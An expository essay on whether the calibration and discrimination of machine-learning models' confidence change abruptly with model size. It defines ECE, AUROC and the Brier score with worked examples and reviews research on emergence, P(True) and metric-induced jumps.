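# Whether calibration and discrimination of model confidence change abruptly with scale

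## Calibration, discrimination and the meanings of "abrupt"

A machine-learning model that labels an image or answers a question can usually also give its confidence, a number that users tend to read as the probability that the answer is right. How far they can rely on this number depends on its calibration and discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. It discriminates well if it separates right answers from wrong ones, so that someone who checks the least confident answers first will find most of the errors. A system that sends its most doubtful answers to a human reviewer depends on discrimination. Anyone who weighs the stated risk of an error against the harm it would cause needs calibration as well.

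Both properties change as models grow, whether in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training computation or training data. The direction of the change has differed between kinds of model. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers of increasing depth and width and found that calibration got worse while accuracy improved. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four language models from the AI company Anthropic and found that the larger ones were better calibrated in almost all cases. The dispute here is about the shape of such trends, which matters because developers can predict how reliable a large model's confidence will be from tests on small models if reliability improves gradually, but not if it appears suddenly at some size.

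### Where a confidence comes from

A confidence signal is any number that someone takes as a model's probability of being right. Models yield several, by quite different routes.

One route runs through zero-shot classifiers, models that assign labels described in a prompt without having seen training examples for the task. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the best-known of them, CLIP, on 400 million pairs of images and texts to predict which text belongs to which image. To classify a new image, the user writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP turns the image and each text into vectors and computes the cosine similarity $s_c$ between the image and the text for label $c$, which is higher the more nearly the two vectors point the same way. It then multiplies the similarities by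 a constant, which *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives as 100. The products are the logits, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28 to "cat", 0.26 to "lynx" and 0.23 to "dog". Multiplying these by 100 gives logits of 28, 26 and 23, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. If the constant is 50 instead, the confidence in "cat" falls to 0.69, even though the image and vectors are the same. If the constant stays at 100 but the user leaves out "lynx", the confidence rises to 0.99. Confidence therefore depends on the sharpness of the softmax and the choice of labels, as well as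 on what the model has learned about cats.

Language models can serve as zero-shot classifiers in much the same way, with a softmax over the answer letters of a multiple-choice question. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because a correct answer can take many forms ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president") and the model spreads its probability over all of them. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens (word fragments) in an answer. An unusual wording can lower this mean even when the content is right.

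P(True) avoids the problem of wording by using a second question. Kadavath and colleagues first had the model answer a question. They then put the question and the proposed answer back into a prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability the model gave to each option. P(True) is the probability of "(A) True". Because it is a token probability, computing it requires access to the model's output distribution.

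Researchers can measure verbalised confidence from the model's text alone. The model writes "90%" or "fairly sure", and the researcher uses the number as given or converts the phrase to one. The term "verbalized probability" comes from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, which trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to attach such statements to its answers. Tao and colleagues asked for a number directly and also had a separate language model score the hedging ("probably", "might") in each response. Models give a usable number only when they follow the instructions, and Tao and colleagues excluded responses that broke the required format. Small models break the format more often, so a comparison across sizes may use a more select set of answers from small models.

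The same model can be well calibrated in the probabilities it assigns to answer letters but badly calibrated in the confidence percentages it states. A claim that calibration changes at some model size is therefore incomplete unless the confidence signal is specified.

### Three measures and ten answers

Formally, a confidence signal has perfect calibration if, for every value $p$, the answers with confidence $p$ are right with probability $p$. No finite test can check every value, so researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

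$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence there. Zero is perfect. Conventions differ: Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and the choice can move the result.

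For discrimination the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The name comes from a plot of hits against false alarms, but the quantity has a simpler meaning as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, write it as a sum over all pairs of a right answer $i$ from the set $P$ and a wrong answer $j$ from the set $N$, with confidences $r_i$ and $r_j$:

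$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{r_i > r_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{r_i = r_j\}\Bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as one half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer receives higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) points out. AUROC is therefore undefined for a model too small to get anything right on a test.

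The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $r_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - y_i)^2$$

For example, a model might give ten answers, seven of them right. Five answers have confidence 0.9, and four of those are right. Three have confidence 0.7, and two of those are right. The last two have confidence 0.5, and one of those is right.

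For the ECE, each confidence level forms its own bin. At confidence 0.9 the accuracy is 0.8, a gap of 0.1 with weight 5/10. At 0.7 the accuracy is 0.667, a gap of 0.033 with weight 3/10, and at 0.5 there is no gap. The ECE is the weighted sum of these gaps, 0.05 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.06.

The AUROC compares each of the 7 right answers with each of the 3 wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. A pair counts for 1 point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two tie. There is one wrong answer at each confidence level, so the four right answers at 0.9 get 2.5 points each, the two at 0.7 get 1.5 each, and the one at 0.5 gets 0.5. The total is 10 + 3 + 0.5 = 13.5 points out of 21, for an AUROC of 0.643.

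At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference for the Brier score is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for the wrong one. At 0.7, it is 0.09 for each right answer and 0.49 for the wrong one, and at 0.5 it is 0.25 for each of the two answers. The squared differences add up to 2.02 over ten answers, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.202.

### How the two properties come apart

If the same model gave the same ten answers with a confidence of 0.7 on each, its ECE would be 0, which is perfect calibration, because 70% of the answers are right. But all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer would be tied, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence would not help find the three errors.

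Conversely, rescaling the confidences can change calibration without changing discrimination. A strictly increasing function keeps the higher of any two confidences higher, so every comparison in the AUROC formula comes out the same and the AUROC does not change. Song and colleagues prove this pair by pair, and add that the Brier score can rise, fall or stay the same. The ECE can also change. The table compares two rescalings of the ten answers' confidences with the constant signal.

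| Confidence signal for the same ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 (original) | 0.060 | 0.643 | 0.202 |
| Rescaled to 0.8, 0.667 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.643 | 0.197 |
| Rescaled to 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.276 | 0.643 | 0.283 |
| 0.7 throughout | 0 | 0.5 | 0.210 |

The third row resembles a model that gives near-certain confidence for every answer but still ranks the answers through small differences in confidence. If the model rounds all three levels to the same number, the function is no longer strictly increasing, the answers tie, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. Saturation, where nearly all stated confidences are at the top of the range, can therefore damage discrimination as well as calibration.

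Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. Guo and colleagues divided a network's logits by a single fitted constant, the temperature, before the softmax. For a 110-layer network on a test with 100 image classes, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted label. No comparable method exists for repairing a poor ranking, which *proxymate* (2026) concludes needs a new signal, from retraining, new features or another model. A model size at which good discrimination first appeared would therefore matter more than one at which the ECE fell, because a developer with some labelled data can often lower a smaller model's ECE after training.

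When there are more than two labels, changing the temperature can change how a classifier's predictions rank by confidence. Suppose the top label for one image leads its only rival by one logit, and the top label for another leads each of three rivals by two. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.71. Halving the temperature doubles all the gaps, and the confidences become 0.88 and 0.95. Temperature scaling can therefore shift the AUROC of a many-label classifier a little, although it leaves accuracy unchanged.

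The two properties can also vary separately in practice. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared solar flare forecasts and found that the Korean Space Weather Agency's were well calibrated but discriminated poorly, while Trinity College Dublin's discriminated better but were poorly calibrated. In language models, Kadavath and colleagues found that adding more worked examples to the P(True) prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC.

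Dimitriadis and colleagues also split the Brier score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. For the original ten answers, this gives 0.005 − 0.013 + 0.210 = 0.202. The uncertainty term is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of positive outcomes. In weather forecasting, this term is the same for every forecaster predicting the same events. When a model rates its own answers, however, $a$ is the model's accuracy, which changes with size. If a model's confidence always equals its accuracy, its Brier score is 0.048 when it is right 5% of the time and 0.25 when it is right half the time, although calibration and discrimination are the same in both cases. Kadavath and colleagues encountered this on programming problems, where their small models nearly always failed and so could easily get a low Brier score.

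### Three claims that "abrupt" can express

In its plainest sense, "abrupt" describes the curve of ECE or AUROC against model size. A change is abrupt if the curve jumps to a new level or bends to a new slope within a narrow range of sizes, and the results of smaller models gave no reason to expect it. A steep but steady trend does not qualify. Either calibration or discrimination could change abruptly, for better or worse.

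A more specific claim is that performance stays near chance up to a critical scale and then rises well above it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the typical curve for emergent abilities, which it defines as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have. The claim can be applied to discrimination, where chance is an AUROC of 0.5, but not to calibration, because the ECE has no chance level. A model that guesses blindly among four options and gives each a probability of 0.25 is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is 0. People who describe calibration as "emerging from chance" usually mean that discrimination or accuracy did. The paper itself describes calibration as measuring whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, which is closer to discrimination, but then plots the ECE.

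The remaining claim is that a method or decision rule starts to work at some size, although the underlying quantities change smoothly. Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent if it brings no benefit over the ordinary method until models are large enough. Their example is P(True), which they report as beating the standard multiple-choice method on calibration only in the largest of Anthropic's four models, with 52 billion parameters. Two smooth curves can produce such a result. If one method's ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.08 to 0.06 over three sizes and the other's falls from 0.20 to 0.11 to 0.05, the second method becomes the better one at the third size. The same can happen with a decision rule. Suppose a company accepts answers without review only if at least 95% of those with confidence above 0.9 are right. If that share rises from 92% to 94% to 96% over three sizes, the company will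 start accepting answers without review at the third size.

A usability threshold can matter a great deal to the company without being evidence that anything sudden happened inside the models. A rise in AUROC from chance is stronger evidence, since a curve that is flat at 0.5 and then climbs must bend somewhere. But the bend can be gentle, and a small test may be too noisy to distinguish an AUROC of 0.52 from one of 0.50.

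### What a finite set of sizes can show

Every test of these claims uses a handful of models. Kadavath and colleagues used four, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. If a quantity looks unchanged up to 12 billion and quite different at 52 billion, it changed somewhere within a 4.3-fold increase in size. A vertical step at 30 billion parameters and a smooth ramp across the whole interval would fit the measurements equally well. Mathematical discontinuity does not strictly apply to parameter counts, which are whole numbers, and no such experiment could demonstrate it anyway, because a continuous curve can be drawn through any finite number of points.

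Testing models of intermediate size can bound the width of the transition. A model of 25 billion parameters would cut the interval roughly in half on a logarithmic scale. If its result matched the 12-billion model's, the change would lie above 25 billion, and if it matched the 52-billion model's, the change would lie below. Three added models, including this one, each placed in the middle of the remaining interval, would confine a sudden change to a factor of about 1.2 in size. A result halfway between the two levels would rule out a single clean jump, unless statistical tests showed that noise could explain it.

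The models must also form a size series, meaning that they belong to one family and differ in size but not in training. Radford and colleagues trained eight original CLIP models, spread over almost two orders of magnitude of computation, but five used one type of image network and three used another, so the longest series has only five models. The three largest of those five are spaced about a factor of four apart in computation, so a transition between two neighbours could be anything from a sudden step to a gradual change across the whole fourfold range.

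### Three views

Researchers and commentators read the evidence in three main ways. The first view is that reliable confidence is an emergent ability, which small models lack and large ones acquire at a certain size. It most naturally draws on Wei and colleagues, who include P(True) in their list of emergent abilities. The second view accepts the jumps in the published plots but holds that the underlying probabilities change gradually, and that a threshold or a coarse metric produces the jumps. The third view is that size matters less than how developers train a model and how users elicit its confidence. Tao and colleagues offer some support for this view from Qwen3, a family of open models. At the same size, versions with further training after pretraining had lower ECE and higher AUROC than versions without it, and switching on a reasoning mode improved the estimates again. Larger Qwen3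 models also generally did better, which suggests that size still has some effect.

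## The view that reliable confidence appears suddenly at a certain size

The view that reliable confidence is an emergent ability takes its definition and main evidence from Wei and colleagues. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results, because those models lack it altogether. They liken the change to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water. Most of their examples concern accuracy. On a simple arithmetic test, for instance, the GPT-3 models score close to zero until performance rises sharply at 13 billion parameters.

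"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" extends its definition of emergence to techniques that help only in large enough models, and this extension brings in confidence. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, overtakes direct answering on mathematical word problems only at around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions makes models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and much larger ones better. The sizes vary widely. Training a model to write out its working helps with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters upwards, while toxicity classification in Gopher, a model family from DeepMind, is listed as emerging at 7.1 billion.

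The only entry about confidence reads "Calibration via P(True)". Wei and colleagues place its emergence at 52 billion parameters and $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that training requires. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. The Anthropic model in question trained on 850 billion tokens, which gives

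$$6 \times (52 \times 10^{9}) \times (850 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.65 \times 10^{23}$$

and agrees with the entry. (An appendix to the same paper prints $2.65 \times 10^{22}$ for this model. That must be a slip, because it is less than half the figure given there for the 12-billion-parameter model.) All four Anthropic models trained on the same number of tokens, so their computation grows in proportion to their parameters, and a plot against either quantity has the same shape. The amount of training data never varies in this series, which therefore holds no evidence about a threshold in data.

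Wei and colleagues expect better data or architectures to bring abilities to smaller models than the ones they list, and they give cases where this had already happened. Instruction fine-tuning first worked only at 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got it to work in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests for language models, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 stayed near chance with 175 billion. A defensible version of the view is therefore that reliable confidence appears at some size among models trained alike, though that size may differ between families. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still refers readers to Wei and colleagues for a list of 137 emergent abilities, although it acknowledges that the choice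 of metric may account for some of them.

### Why combined skills might arrive late

Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for why such thresholds exist, but offered some intuitions. A problem that takes many sequential steps may need a network with enough layers, and a test of factual knowledge may need enough parameters to store the facts. Neither intuition applies easily to confidence.

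A better argument for a sudden appearance is that stating confidence usefully takes several skills at once. A model that writes "70%" must follow the requested format, detect that its answer may be wrong, and convert that likelihood of error to a suitable number. If the skills succeed independently, the chance that all three succeed is the product of their separate chances. If each skill's chance of success rises steadily over four model sizes, from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the product rises from 0.027 to 0.125, 0.343 and 0.729. A straight line through the products for the two smallest models would predict 0.321 for the largest, less than half the actual value.

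*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) works through a similar argument for diffusion models, which generate images. In its toy model, an ability requires $n$ simpler ones, each of which the network learns with probability $p$ at every step of training and never forgets. After $t$ steps, the chance that the network has learned all of them is

$$P(n) = \bigl(1 - (1-p)^t\bigr)^n$$

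With $p = 0.1$, a single skill is more likely than not to be in place after 7 steps, three skills together after 15, and ten after 26. The rise is also narrower for a combination of skills on the logarithmic axis normally used to plot scale. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes a 22-fold increase in training time for one skill but a 5.4-fold increase for three, so a combination can look much more abrupt than its parts. However, the formula describes training time, and applying it to model size also requires assuming that skills accumulate with size in a similar way.

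*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) derives that if a model performs reasonably on single skills, a tenfold increase in scale should bring similar performance on pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase should do the same for groups of four. These are lower bounds, so real models might improve faster. The result supports the sudden view less than it first appears to, because the performance curve for a combination of skills is the same as the curve for a single skill, reached at a lower training loss. Combined skills may appear late, but a researcher who had measured single skills in small models could work out roughly when to expect them.

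The bend also depends on the assumption that the three skills succeed independently. If they tend to succeed on the same questions, the chance that all succeed can be as high as the chance for any one of them. In the four-size example, it would then rise from 0.3 to 0.9 in equal steps, with no bend. Wei and colleagues suggest building an artificial task out of several sub-tasks and measuring how each improves with scale. For stated confidence, this would mean separately recording how often a model gives a valid number, how well its internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, and how closely the stated number follows those probabilities.

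It is also hard to explain the entry in the table with the argument from combined skills, because P(True) is a token probability and the model never has to express its doubt as a percentage. The argument makes a late rise plausible for verbalised confidence, which is a different signal.

### A classifier whose calibration does change sharply

For one simple kind of classifier, theorists can derive calibration exactly as a function of size, and the curve does contain a sharp feature. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, analysed a two-layer network whose first layer has random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the second layer, which has $p$ parameters and learns from $n$ examples with two possible labels. The inputs are random vectors, and a noisy rule of known form produces the labels. The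 true probability $f_\star(x)$ of a label is therefore available for every input $x$, and can be compared with the classifier's confidence $\hat{f}(x)$. At a confidence level $\ell$, the miscalibration is

$$\Delta_\ell = \ell - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_\star(x) \mid \hat{f}(x) = \ell\bigr]$$

that is, the stated confidence minus the average true probability among inputs that receive it. At a confidence of 0.75, perfect calibration gives 0. The worst value is 0.25, where confidence has no relation to the truth.

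Clarté and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and added parameters. With almost no penalty on large weights, miscalibration peaked near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the classifier can first fit every training label. A well-chosen penalty removed a similar peak in the error rate but not the one in miscalibration. Calibration can therefore change sharply at a size where accuracy changes smoothly, which is probably the best theoretical support for the view that reliable confidence appears suddenly.

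This supports a different kind of change from the lasting improvement that the emergence view needs, though. With almost no penalty, or with one tuned for accuracy, the classifier is overconfident at every size, and more so near the threshold. Temperature scaling also removed the peak and left a miscalibration of about 0.1%. Even after this, inputs with the same confidence differed more in their best achievable probabilities near the threshold than away from it, and rescaling by a single constant cannot correct that. Clarté and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the theory assumes Gaussian inputs and an untrained first layer.

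In the Anthropic series, the smallest of the four models had about 1,060 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 16. If tokens count as the theory's examples, all four models were too small to reach the threshold. The largest was closest to it and should have had the worst calibration, but its measured calibration was the best of the four.

### The experiments on Anthropic's four models

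Those measurements come from Kadavath and colleagues, the source of the P(True) entry. Their four models, the smallest with 800 million parameters, shared one architecture and training set-up. They left out smaller models, which did badly on many of the tests, so the series starts at too large a size to show where useful confidence begins. Nearly all the results are for models that had only been pretrained. Versions fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, looked badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

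The simplest experiments used multiple-choice questions with lettered options. On BIG-Bench tasks in this format, calibration improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt included five worked examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the text of an option instead of its letter. It was also much worse on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not fix this. Choosing it correctly requires a model to judge whether any of the other answers is right, rather than only compare them with each other.

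Kadavath and colleagues then tested models' judgements of single answers that the models had not written themselves. For each multiple-choice question, they took the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option, showed them separately, and asked whether each was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

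Judging its own answers was harder for a model. The tests were trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a story (Lambada), arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and Python programming (HumanEval). The paper's "zero-shot" prompt held six fixed examples written by the researchers but none from the test itself. With this prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives that its answer is correct, was poorly calibrated even at 52 billion parameters, where almost every arithmetic answer received more than 0.5. It still visibly separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding twenty examples from the test to the prompt brought the probabilities reasonably close to how often the answers were right. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

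Larger models did better in almost every case. Kadavath and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on those it gave a P(True) above 0.5, and the gap widened as models grew. The calibration curves need the same caution as the Brier scores on programming, because small models also failed almost always on arithmetic and school mathematics, and could appear well calibrated by giving every answer a probability near zero.

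Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of other sizes, and measured the AUROC for every pairing. Larger models were better judges, but answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. So when each model judges its own answers, larger models face a harder test, and the resulting curve of AUROC against size reflects both better judgement and answers that are harder to judge. The curve could stay flat while judgement improved, or bend because the answers had changed. Having all four models judge the same set of answers would separate the two effects.

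In the remaining experiments, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, recorded which were correct, and fine-tuned the model with an additional output that learned to predict the result. They had also tried training models to state their confidence in words, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gains. The table gives the results for two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained on trivia alone and the other on every task except GSM8k.

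| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows discrimination without calibration. A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. On Lambada, the trivia-trained model's Brier score of 0.431 is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get, because the model gave low probabilities throughout. These differences all occur at a single model size. Changing only the training data raised the AUROC on Lambada from 0.606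 to 0.853. The same increase between two neighbouring models in a size series would look like a striking case of emergence.

The AUROC of the trivia-trained models generally rose with size across the four sizes on the tests they had not trained for, and the smallest models had higher calibration error than the largest on trivia itself. Better prediction need not mean better self-knowledge, since a model might have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to questions that only it got right and 0.408 to those that only model B got right. Model B gave an average of 0.477 to questions that only it got right and 0.409 to those that only model A got right. The models had learned something about themselves, but the difference was only about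 six percentage points. P(IK) also responded to the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article preceded the question.

Kadavath and colleagues used the entropy of a model's answers to the same question, a measure of their spread, to predict failure. Widely varied answers can indicate that the model does not know the right one. On programming problems, however, the AUROC of this signal fell as models grew. The larger models solved more problems and often wrote several different correct programs, so varied answers no longer indicated failure.

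### Two smooth curves can cross

Kadavath and colleagues describe calibration and self-evaluation as improving with size, and do not single out 52 billion parameters as a threshold. The threshold comes from how Wei and colleagues used one of Kadavath and colleagues' comparisons. Wei and colleagues describe a technique in which models propose answers and then judge them, but the accompanying panel plots ECE for two curves labelled "Letter choices" and "T/F". This matches the figure in which Kadavath and colleagues compare lettered options with true/false judgements on BIG-Bench, where the test supplied the answers. The plotted result is therefore almost certainly about supplied answers. When models judged their own answers, zero-shot calibration was poor even in the largest model, and became reasonable only with examples from the test.

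Another weakness of the comparison is that the ECE measures different things in the two formats. With lettered options, it measures whether the model's confidence in its preferred option matches how often that option is right. In the true/false format, it applies to the model's judgment of a single option, and half the options are correct by design. The two tasks differ in difficulty and in the range of confidence they allow, so a lower ECE in one format does not show that the format is a better way to measure the model's confidence in the same answer.

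Even if we ignore these problems, the true/false format could have overtaken the lettered one simply because two smooth curves crossed. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the smaller models' results are enough to predict the crossing.

| Model size | ECE, lettered options | ECE, true/false | True/false ECE divided by lettered ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 8.0% | 16.0% | 2.0 |
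| Second | 6.0% | 9.3% | 1.55 |
| Third | 4.5% | 5.4% | 1.2 |
| Largest | 3.4% | 3.1% | 0.91 |

Each step up in size multiplies the error of the lettered format by about 0.75 and that of the true/false format by about 0.58. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic axis, such as the one Wei and colleagues used for the ECE. The true/false format is worse at the first three sizes and better at the fourth, so it meets their criterion for an emergent technique. Yet each format's error falls by about the same factor between the third and fourth sizes as it did between earlier ones. A researcher with only the three smaller models could have predicted the reversal by multiplying the third model's errors, 4.5 for the lettered format and 5.4 for true/false, by 0.75 and 0.58. If the sizes were those of the Anthropic models, the lines would cross at roughly 33 billion parameters.

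The criterion for techniques is weaker than the definition of an emergent ability, which requires that the ability cannot be predicted from smaller models. It considers only which of two methods is better at each size, not by how much. If the invented true/false errors had been 16%, 15%, 14% and 3.1%, barely improving until a sudden drop at the end, the entry in the table would have been the same. Each method's own curve is needed to tell whether its error fell suddenly or the two curves merely crossed. A claim that P(True) suddenly became calibrated would require the true/false errors to depart from their earlier trend between 12 and 52 billion parameters.

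## The view that change is gradual and the metric makes the jump

Gradual trends can look sudden when curves cross. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives a more general explanation. It argues that a model's outputs can improve smoothly with size while the researcher's choice of metric makes the improvement look like a jump. Its examples concern accuracy, and it proposes switching to a smoother metric. That is harder to do for confidence, because ECE and AUROC can themselves jump when a model's probabilities have hardly changed.

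### From smooth token probabilities to sharp accuracy

The argument starts from the observation that a language model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that it follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$. The probability $p$ of getting a single token right is then

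$$p(N) = \exp\bigl(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\bigr)$$

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the researcher counts an answer as right only if all $k$ of its tokens are right. If the tokens succeed independently, accuracy is $p^k$. With ten tokens, a rise in $p$ from 0.9 to 0.98 lifts accuracy from 0.35 to 0.82. A larger rise in $p$, from 0.5 to 0.7, lifts it only from 0.001 to 0.03. Plotted against size, accuracy stays near zero for a long stretch and then shoots up, although nothing sudden happened to $p$.

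The expected number of wrong tokens, $k(1-p)$, falls linearly as $p$ rises. With $k = 10$, it falls from 5 to 3 as $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and from 1 to 0.2 as $p$ goes from 0.9 to 0.98. Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar measure, the token edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. They concede that tokens do not succeed independently, but find that assuming independence reproduces the shape of the published curves.

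Some metrics change in a step. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. Small tests also make gradual change look more abrupt. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and so appear to lack the ability.

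### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the GPT-3 models then publicly available, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size, but token edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved smoothly. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model had above-chance accuracy, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^k$ predicts.

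"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveys BIG-Bench. An automatic score, which divides the total change across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next, flagged possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. This suggests that the choice of metric produces the jumps, but how strongly depends on how many tasks used each metric, since a metric used for most tasks would account for most of the listed abilities anyway. The 39 metrics include neither the ECE nor the AUROC, so the survey applies to confidence only by analogy.

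Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on LaMDA, a family of dialogue models from Google. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared.

The researchers also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single images, but abruptly when scored on whether they got every image in a set right. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that a metric created any particular jump in the literature.

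The claim became weaker between versions. The preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the published paper says it may be responsible for some of them and that others may be real. Both versions also warn about chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million), and a few will look emergent by chance. Anyone who tries several confidence signals, binning schemes and tests runs the same risk.

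### How sharp accuracy carries over to the ECE

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so if the scoring method makes accuracy change sharply, the expected calibration error (ECE) can change sharply too. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on every token, so that tokens with probability 0.9 are right 90% of the time. It gives ten-token answers, and the researcher uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence. If every token has probability p, the confidence is p, but the accuracy of the whole answer is p^10.

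| Probability of each token | Confidence (geometric mean) | Accuracy on ten tokens | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.55 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.817 | 0.16 |

The model is perfectly calibrated token by token in every row, but averaging the probabilities makes the ECE get worse, recover a little and then drop steeply. A researcher could easily report from this that calibration emerges at the last step. Multiplying the probabilities instead would give an ECE of zero in every row.

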